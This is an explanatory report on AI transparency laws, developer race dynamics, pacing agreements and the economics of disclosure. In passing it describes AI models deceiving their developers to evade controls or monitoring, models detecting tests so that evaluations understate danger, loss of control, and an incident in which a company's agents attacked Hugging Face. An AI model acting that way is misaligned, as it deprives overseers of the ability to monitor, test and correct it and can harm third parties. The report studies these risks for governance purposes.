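# Whether transparency requirements improve AI governance: what registries, public safety evaluations and incident reports have and have not achieved

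## What AI transparency laws require and what they are meant to achieve

A *transparency requirement* is a legal duty to give the public or a regulator information about an AI system or its developer. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law imposing such duties on developers of the most capable AI models. The European Union's AI Act has imposed comparable duties since August 2025, and China also has filing rules. The three state laws are less strict than a licensing system because they largely let the developer decide how safe a model has to be, and require it to tell others what it decided and what it found. The European law also requires developers to assess and reduce the risks.

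These laws provide for *public disclosure*, which means publishing information for anyone to read, and *confidential reporting*, which means giving it to a regulator or other official body that does not publish it.

### Frontier models and what their developers know

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a broad data set, produces general outputs and can adapt to many different tasks. Today's chatbots and coding agents run on foundation models, the most capable of which are called *frontier models*. Because capability is hard to define in a statute, the three states use computing power as a proxy. A model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that trains one is a *frontier developer*. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual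 revenue.

The EU's strictest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, used estimates from May 2026 to count three models above the state threshold and around fifteen between the two thresholds. Analysts cited in Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) expect about 30 models above the state threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These are all estimates by outsiders, who don't have the developers' own figures.

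A developer has access to its model before outsiders do. It sees the training data, the test results, the security failures and how customers use the product. It may also use the model in its own work, including before release, which is called *internal deployment*. In February 2025, for example, Anthropic wrote that its next model might well need stricter safeguards, which it reserved for models able to give people with basic technical training significant help in making weapons of mass destruction. Outsiders without access to that model could not have given this warning. By May, Anthropic had added the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

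*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites both statements. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter AI bill. It compares AI companies with energy companies, which did not fully share their insights into climate change with policymakers or the public, but adds that AI companies do not necessarily have the same motives. It also cites an index that scored 14 major developers on how much they told the public in 2024. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for safeguards and 15% for the effects of models once in use.

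### The four instruments

The laws rely on four main instruments, which differ in who gets the information and at what point in a model's life.

A *model registry* is an official list on which AI models, systems or their developers must appear, with required facts about each. From January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois, and each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons. Neither statute requires information about what the models can do, although the regulators may add to the form. In the EU, developers notify the European Commission of individual models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* notes that this notice can be due before training is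 complete, since developers have to plan their computing power in advance.

A *safety framework* is a developer's written plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. Under the state laws, a large frontier developer must publish one on its website, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It must also follow the framework. Anyone can read the plan, in principle well before the developer releases its next model.

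When a developer releases a model, it publishes a *system card*, also called a model card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The most important part for severe risks is the *safety evaluations*, which test what a model can do or tends to do that could cause harm, such as guiding a beginner through making a known pathogen. The states require a "transparency report" before or at the moment of deployment, and accept a system card in its place. "Deploy" here means making the model available to third parties, so purely internal use does not trigger this requirement. For internal use, a large developer instead sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, by default every three months.

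The last instrument is the incident report, which comes after something has gone wrong. SB 53, the California law, obliges developers to report a category of event called a *critical safety incident*. In the statute's text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, the category has four branches:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
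- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The threshold for "catastrophic" is high. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed routes, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

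Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois cover the same four types of incident but require a report within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe that one has occurred. If lives are in imminent danger, developers in all three states must notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public sees only a yearly summary without names, the first of which is due in California from January 2027. In the EU, the *EU AI Act* requires developers to report to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice defines this as two to fifteen days, depending on severity. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026).

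### From a document to a lower risk

None of these documents makes a model safer by itself. Bommasani and colleagues call transparency an instrumental goal, meaning that it is worth pursuing for what it leads to. Suppose a new model can help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. For a transparency requirement to lower that risk, the following steps have to happen in order.

1. The information exists: someone has run a test good enough to find the ability. A requirement improves matters here if developers run tests that they would otherwise have skipped.
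2. The information falls within the duty. Progress means fewer serious facts that no law obliges anyone to report.
3. The developer discloses it truthfully. The measure of success is a statement that holds up when somebody with access checks it.
4. Someone able to act understands it. This can fail even with a willing developer. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who had read OpenAI's published biology tests for its o1-preview model and could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, or whether OpenAI could tell.
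5. That party acts. A regulator opens an inquiry, a customer holds back, or a rival adopts the same safeguard. Rivals may face a *coordination problem*, a situation in which each party would do better if all acted together, but none is sure enough of the others to act first.
6. The developer changes its conduct, for example by delaying a release that it would otherwise have gone ahead with.
7. The risk falls, and does not simply move to another company or to models that nobody outside can see.

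Transparency can work without every link in the chain. A developer that knows it will have to publish a bad result may fix the problem before publishing. Bommasani and colleagues expect something similar, a "race to the top" in which companies adopt better practices because others would notice if they did not. Public authorities can also strengthen defences against a pathogen even if the developer changes nothing. But when a law depends on the full chain, every link must hold. If each of the seven links had an independent 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about 20% of the time.

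A count of published documents is weak evidence that a transparency law has succeeded. It shows that developers have disclosed something, but not that the contents are true or complete, or that anybody understood them, acted on them or became safer. Some of the documents would have appeared anyway: the California legislature wrote into SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Others may contain no *safety-critical information*, meaning information that would change what a competent regulator does about a severe risk. For example, a regulator worried about pathogens would learn almost nothing from what SB 53 requires a frontier developer below the $500 million revenue threshold to publish: its website address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

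The later links are much harder to observe. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour transparency, concede that its effects are often hard to measure because they are diffuse and indirect.

### The case for requiring disclosure

The argument for these laws starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an assessment by 96 experts. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose useless measures, but one that waits for strong evidence may be too late to prevent harm. To ease this dilemma, Bommasani and colleagues propose beginning with rules that produce evidence. Requiring companies to disclose information is useful whether one thinks the risks are serious or overstated, because it will help show which view is right. Governments can also use the disclosures to see where their existing powers fall short and which companies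 to focus their limited enforcement effort on.

They call their approach "trust but verify". The law lets developers design their own safety practices because developers understand their systems better than any agency does, while outsiders can check the developers' claims with the help of independent testers and protected whistleblowers. The history of tobacco is their main warning against omitting verification, because the suppression of independent research deprived consumers of choice and weakened state efforts to protect them. On cost, they argue that companies already produce much of the information for their own purposes.

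Voluntary disclosure had also been inconsistent. Google and OpenAI had both publicly committed to reporting on significant new models, but according to Transformer, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information on its safety tests, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1.

This reasoning still has supporters now that SB 53 is in effect. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer led and Ziosi co-wrote, repeats the evidence dilemma and treats SB 53 as a first answer to it. But it adds that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

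### The case against, and three ways information stays out

Some object that mandatory disclosure can reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses, take up staff time, and, in the United States, run into constitutional limits on compelled speech. Bommasani and colleagues answer that industry norms are still so immature that companies could be much more open with little or no harm to these other interests. That seems right for general facts about tests and safeguards, but less clearly so for the details of a dangerous ability, which may be what a regulator needs.

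Other critics doubt that the laws work at all. They argue that mandates collect harmless paperwork while the facts that matter go undisclosed, and that the paperwork then makes stronger rules look unnecessary. Scholars call this "transparency washing". The history of the state laws gives this worry some support, since CSIS found that the more demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Supporters and critics disagree less than it seems, because Bommasani and colleagues also say that transparency is often insufficient without verification. The two sides differ over how much safety-critical information the laws bring out, and there are three distinct ways such information can stay undisclosed.

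**The information may never be produced.** Testing methods are new, and models can often detect that they are being tested, so even an honest evaluation may understate a danger. A disclosure law can also encourage *strategic ignorance*, which means choosing not to investigate a risk because knowing about it would create a duty or a liability. SB 53 leaves some room for this. The summaries on internal deployment cover "any assessment" of the risk, so a developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarize, and the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it. But a large developer must also publish a framework for how it assesses these risks and then follow it, so it cannot stop testing altogether without violating that framework.

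A transparency law can miss important facts because its definitions exclude them. Model weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, so copying them in effect copies the model. Yet under the first part of the definition of a reportable incident in California's SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury. The EU Code of Practice lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, with a five-day reporting deadline. The computing threshold also excludes smaller models, which may turn out to be dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, and the state's Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year.

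**The developer withholds or redacts the fact.** All three states let a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A developer might also lie. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but someone has to be able to detect them. Confidential reporting withholds less, because the regulator gets the information and only researchers, rivals and the public do not. Whether that matters depends on which of them could have done something about the risk.

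These failures need different remedies, although they look alike from the outside because each results in a missing warning. Broadening the definition of an incident does nothing about a test that nobody ran, and requiring developers to run tests does little if they may redact the results.

### The main laws

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Three months after SB 53 was signed, New York's governor signed a broader bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on the understanding that the legislature would narrow it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. The New York State Senate's *RAISE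 Act* contains the final text. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* largely follows the same model, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) says it is the first state AI law to require independent audits.

| Law | Enacted | Applies from | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | June 2024 | August 2, 2025; Commission can enforce from August 2, 2026 | European Commission and its AI Office: notices of new models, risk information, incident reports. Public: summary of training data |
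| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Public: safety frameworks, system cards. Office of Emergency Services: incident reports, summaries of risk from internal deployment |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Public: safety frameworks, system cards, list of developers. Office within the Department of Financial Services: disclosure statements, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal deployment |
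| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and yearly audits from January 1, 2028 | Public: safety frameworks, system cards, list of developers, redacted audit reports. State emergency management agency: disclosure statements, summaries of risk from internal deployment. Agency and Attorney General: incident reports, redacted audit reports |

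## When shared information helps rival developers coordinate, and when it does not

One argument for transparency requirements is that a developer will take more care if it can see its rivals doing so. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to test this argument. Whether it holds depends on how much a developer would gain by racing while its rival is careful.

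### Two games between two developers

Suppose two developers each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to be careful or to race. Being careful might mean holding back a release until the safeguards work. The payoffs are in arbitrary units and are the same for both developers. The two games differ in one number.

| A developer's choice | Payoff if its rival is careful | Payoff if its rival races |
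|---|---|---|
| Be careful (both games) | 4 | 0 |
| Race (first game) | 3 | 2 |
| Race (second game) | 5 | 2 |

In the first game, let *p* be the probability that one developer assigns to its rival being careful. Being careful is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Being careful is therefore the better choice when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, or when *p* is above 2/3. Two developers that would both prefer to be careful can still end up racing, and get 2 each instead of 4, because neither is confident enough that the other will be careful. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and credible disclosure can solve it by giving both developers that confidence.

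The disclosure has to be credible, because an unchecked statement may change very little. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is being careful, and the rival then publishes a statement saying that it is. Every careful developer would publish that statement, but so would some fraction *r* of racing ones. The probability that the rival is careful therefore rises to 1/(1 + *r*), which is above 2/3 only if fewer than half of racers would publish it. Racers have a reason to publish it, because a racer gets 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if it isn't.

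Coordination is also harder with more rivals. If one developer that races is enough to spoil the benefits of care, a developer with four rivals needs all four to be careful. Even if it thinks each rival has an independent 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all four are is about 66%, just short of the threshold.

In the second game, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from not racing for any *p*. Even a developer certain that its rival will behave well does better by racing, getting 5 instead of 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and disclosure by itself does not change the developer's best choice.

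Enforcement changes the developers' incentives in the second game. If the expected penalty for racing is more than 1, a developer does best by taking care when its rival does, and the game becomes an assurance game. If the expected penalty is above 2, taking care is best whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so information is still useful as evidence for whoever imposes the penalty.

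Repetition can sometimes replace a formal penalty. Suppose the two developers play the second game many times, and each will race in every later round once the other has raced. A developer that races first gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every round afterwards, so it does better by staying careful if it values each round at more than a third of the one before. This only works if each developer can see what the other did in the previous round. It fails if one round decides the whole race, because there is then no later round in which to retaliate.

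In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what their opponent had done before and on who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Laboratory participants don't run AI companies, but the result suggests that learning how a rival has behaved can have quite different effects from learning that it is ahead.

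### Which game the developers are in

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. According to the statement, each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure exists in both games, since a careful developer facing a racer gets nothing in either. To tell which game the companies are in, we would need to know whether a company would still race if it were sure that the others had slowed down.

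Those who favour racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing adds to the risk of catastrophe, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. If a developer accepts these arguments, its payoff from racing against a careful rival falls. Once that payoff drops from 5 to below 4, the developer is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

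So information about the danger itself can matter more than information about a rival's intentions. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece, describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that points the same way. It has four possible outcomes:

- both sides pause;
- both race;
- both would prefer to pause but fear that the other won't;
- the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up.

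According to the column, the last outcome can be escaped in the model if the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but cutting off its supply of chips does not have the same effect. In the model, agreement is also hardest when the winner's advantage is greatest, and the column quotes President Trump's statement that "Whoever wins AI, wins" as a description of the maximum advantage.

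In at least one recent case, a company's failure changed what a competitor said it wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, explained his new view that the industry must slow down. He cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. This is evidence of a change in stated views, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution became expensive.

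### Race models: when knowing a rival's strength adds to the danger

The developers in the two games are equally strong. Formal models of technology races allow developers to differ in strength, and in some of these models, information can make a disaster more likely.

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

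A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety, so when *μ* is high, a team gains little by skimping.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. They do this for three states of knowledge:

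- **Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is extra risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at total safety if *μ* is at least *en*.
- **Each team knows only its own capability, *x*.** It chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a limit of 1, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks.
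- **Every team knows every capability.** The strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, again up to 1. With a small lead it has to cut precautions to stay in front.

For two teams, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
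|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest state in this model. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to it, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. A company that tests its own models every week is no longer that ignorant, so comparing the last two columns is more useful today. In that comparison, sharing information about capabilities makes disaster more likely when skill matters a lot, and less likely when enmity is moderate and cutting corners gives a large advantage.

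The reversal happens because information changes which teams take risks. When teams know only their own strength, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Such wins quickly become rare as *μ* rises. When every team's strength is known, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, and close races become rare much more slowly. When enmity and *μ* are both low, however, a team that can see it has a comfortable lead no longer needs to take risks.

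Teams in the model cannot observe each other's safety levels or promise to be careful if the others are, yet these possibilities matter most for transparency laws. The model therefore gives reason for caution about sharing information on capability, but not about disclosing safety practices. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder building trust and reaching agreements.

They also assume that the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption in a model of states competing over a dangerous military technology. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when they are more "decisive", meaning that a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning by more. When capabilities are revealed, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states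 that learn they are close have more reason to sacrifice safety.

The size of the lead can greatly affect the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full enmity, a leader that learns it is ahead by 1 takes every precaution, and the risk is zero. If it learns that it is ahead by only 0.1, the risk is 90%.

*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares technical knowledge from its other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side is better off keeping it. But when the rewards for coming first are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

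The documents covered by AI laws contain different kinds of information. A safety framework is mostly about practice. A system card covers both practice and capability, but it probably tells rivals little about capability that they couldn't learn by using the released model. Information about models that a company uses internally and has not released is the most likely to make rivals race. The race models therefore offer one reason to collect summaries of the risks from such use confidentially, as the states chose to do. But a confidential report can't reassure a rival unless the regulator is willing and able to vouch for its contents.

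### Enough openness to verify a deal, but not too much

If developers are in the second game, they need a deal with penalties and someone to check that they are keeping it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the security risk that checking creates. A state will accept limits only if it can see that its rival is complying, but inspections thorough enough to show this may also reveal where the rival's weapons are and how to attack them. Sometimes no level of openness would both reassure one side and keep the other safe, so the two go on arming even though both would have preferred a deal.

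AI developers have a similar problem. To confirm that a company is not racing, an inspector would want to see records of its experiments, training runs and computer use. Those records also contain the algorithms that give the company its lead, and wider access makes it easier to steal the model's weights.

Past treaties often avoided the problem by limiting only what outsiders could observe. The New Indian Express column points out that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance, unlike atmospheric tests. The SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union capped missiles, which satellites could count. But from the outside, a data center where an AI system is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

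Plans for a US–Chinese deal to slow AI development offer four ways of handling the trade-off:

- **Publish almost all the research.** Model weights stay in guarded data centers, but algorithms and experiments become public. This gives up the secret and also much of the reason to race for it, since any advance would reach every competitor at once. Covert projects would get the advances too.
- **Let auditors in and filter what comes out.** Auditors from both countries work inside a secure perimeter, and the public gets reports that both sides have redacted. Researchers can still carry ideas out in their heads.
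- **Keep the auditors inside as well.** Neither researchers nor auditors may leave or communicate what they have learned. This protects algorithms best, but outsiders can barely judge whether the oversight is any good.
- **Ban large-scale AI research.** Inspectors check where the computers are and what they are for. They don't need to see new algorithms, because nobody is supposed to be developing any.

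Publishing the research is the most interesting option for coordination because it would change the payoffs. In the second game, a developer races because it can keep what it wins. If it had to share its discoveries immediately, racing against a careful rival might no longer have a payoff of 5. Requiring this would go far beyond any current law, and it would be a bad choice for a country that feared secret projects more than bad regulation.

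### The pacing proposals of September 2026

The sponsors of the three state laws have concluded that disclosure is not enough. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, September 3, 2026) called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. According to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, the framework is meant to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California led the appeal, and two more state senators signed it.

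The statement's two conditions are that the companies negotiate the framework jointly and that third parties can verify it independently. It doesn't define "pace", which could refer to computing power, the time between releases or the use of AI in research. It also doesn't specify who would verify compliance, what they could inspect, who would see the findings, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. As it stands, the proposal would make compliance visible to some third party but would bind nobody until companies signed something more specific. Visible compliance could be enough in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma would also require a penalty for breaking the agreement.

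American competition law adds a further difficulty. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, such a deal could look like competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection, so the firm considers government involvement important. The penalty clause that the second game requires would presumably make the agreement look more like a cartel.

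Amodei published his own plan on September 12. It begins with "embedded evaluators", outside experts from organizations such as the testing group METR, who would have ongoing access to a company much as employees do. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) mentions offices, access badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei calls embedding them the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

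This is a reasonable answer to the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The evaluators see the company's secrets, and its rivals need to be told only whether it is keeping its commitments. It also partly solves the problem that nobody can measure self-improvement from outside. But the rivals have to trust the evaluators' judgment, and the company has to trust them to keep its secrets, particularly if the same organization works for several competitors. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow. Amodei's second step includes limits on the rate of progress. It requires companies to coordinate, and some forms of coordination need government support.

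### What the White House accord makes visible

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls too, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

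The findings go to the company's own board, and the accord does not promise them to the public, the government or the other signatories. A rival therefore learns little about whether a competitor is being careful beyond the fact that it has signed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor and no single method of testing, so two favourable audits might not mean the same thing. The companies did agree to meet to establish standards and best practices. If those meetings produced a shared test and a published result, the accord could start to give the companies the confidence in one another that an assurance game requires. The audits that Illinois will require go further, because the public will see redacted reports.

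The accord also does not limit the pace of development. The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards* reports that it states no consequences for a company that fails to comply, and that Trump called it "morally binding". Signing carried little risk for careful and racing companies alike, so the six signatures are weak evidence about how any of them will behave.

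The accord is public, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House had been working on a separate framework for reviewing frontier models, which it discussed with the leading companies in August and did not publish. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. Developers that haven't read the rules can hardly use them to predict what their rivals will do.

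Existing state laws may offer a way to make a voluntary promise binding. A large frontier developer could write a pacing commitment into its safety framework, which would give the state grounds to act if the developer broke the commitment. But the developer can change the framework, and its rivals might not find out until a month later.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei credits the White House accord with advocating "similar steps". That description is generous, because an auditor who checks controls for the board may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. Amodei also asks for legislation that would write embedded evaluators into law and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If the legislation included penalties, it could change the best choice even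 for a developer in the second game. Trump, however, has repeatedly said no new rules are needed.

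## How a duty to disclose can reduce what is known

Agreements between developers to share their findings, and laws that make them publish, are useful only if there are findings to share. Some economists argue that a duty to disclose can prevent safety information from being produced, because a company that must publish whatever it learns may prefer not to learn it. Most of their work concerns ordinary products such as drugs and houses, and it grew out of a result that suggests the opposite.

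### Unraveling: why silence can be bad news

Economists call that result *unraveling*. It suggests that disclosure laws are unnecessary, because firms with good news will publish it and customers will think the worst of firms that stay silent. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates unraveling with a seller of boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, buyers know that the seller knows the number, and the seller cannot lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

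With many sellers, the firm with the best product discloses first, to stand out. The second-best firm is then the best of those that haven't disclosed, so it discloses too, and so on until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing. If AI developers were in this position, those with good safety results would publish them, and customers would treat a developer that published nothing as the most dangerous.

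Grossman's argument leaves room for laws against lying. He assumes that sellers don't lie, either because the law forbids it or because they back their statements with warranties, and asks whether a duty to disclose adds anything. He also limits the result to statements that someone can easily check. A doctor can disclose where he ranked in his graduating class, but "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to verify. A developer's statement that its model is safe is also too vague to verify.

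Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the research, list eight conditions that the basic result needs:

- Products differ along a single, clear scale of quality.
- Each seller has complete information about its own product's quality, and buyers do not.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- The seller is a monopolist, or competes in a market where sellers do not react strategically to one another.
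- Customers will pay something for any improvement in quality.
- Customers are all alike.
- Customers draw the right conclusion from silence.
- Everyone knows how quality varies across the market.

Several of these conditions fail for the severe risks of frontier models. A model can be safe in one respect and dangerous in another, so models can't be ranked on a single scale of safety. Customers may also be unwilling to pay for safety that mostly benefits other people. If someone uses a model to make a pathogen, for example, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers.

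Even where customers do bear the risk, they may not be suspicious enough of silence. In the experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants with private information disclosed it only when it was favourable. Many recipients trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Rare disasters provide little such feedback.

Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin say this is why no cigarette manufacturer wanted to publicize the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes may be less harmful than others. The developer of the safest model might likewise stay silent if its results would alarm people about every model, including its own.

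### Why a firm may choose not to find out

The most important condition here is that sellers have complete information about their products. Grossman's apple seller has already counted the apples, but a developer has to run tests to learn whether its model can help a beginner make a pathogen, and it can choose not to run them.

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they called paradoxical. In the simplest case, testing is free. If the seller may keep the result to itself, testing can't hurt, so buyers assume that every seller has tested and treat silence as a sign of a bad result. Sellers with anything better than the worst result therefore disclose it. If disclosure is mandatory and every seller obeys, silence means that the seller hasn't tested. Buyers then treat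 the product as average, and a seller that prefers this to gambling on the result doesn't test.

In practice, testing costs money, and customers often can't tell whether a silent firm has tested. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this case in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm with a bad result stays silent and looks the same as one that never tested, so unraveling stops partway. But testing is also worth more to a firm than it would be under a mandatory rule, partly because the firm can hide a bad result and partly because customers suspect untested firms of hiding one.

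An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a product is equally likely to do its customer 2 or 6 units of harm, and that demand falls steadily as the price rises. Let the firm's profit be (10 − *h*)², where *h* is the harm customers expect.

- **Mandatory disclosure.** A firm that tests earns 64 if the result is good and 16 if it is bad, or 40 on average. If it doesn't test, customers expect the average harm of 4, and it earns 36. The test is worth 4 to the firm.
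- **Voluntary disclosure, when half of all firms have tested.** The silent firms are those that never tested and those with bad results. Customers expect about 4.7 units of harm from them, so each earns about 28.4. A firm that tests earns 64 or 28.4, or about 46.2 on average. The test is worth about 17.8 to the firm.

The information is worth 8 to society by Polinsky and Shavell's measure. Firms in this example therefore have too little reason to test when disclosure is mandatory and too much when it is voluntary. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society overall.

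This conclusion applies only partly to severe AI risks. In the model, the advantage of voluntary disclosure is that more firms discover and publish good news, while bad news stays hidden. The basic model also leaves out the main reason to want developers to test, which is that they can use a bad result to make their products safer. If developers would fix what they found, discouraging tests would do more harm than the model implies.

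*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, gives less support to the argument. It finds that people spend too much on acquiring information when disclosure is voluntary, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Only buyers may need to be allowed to withhold information. An AI developer is a seller, so on this analysis it should have to disclose.

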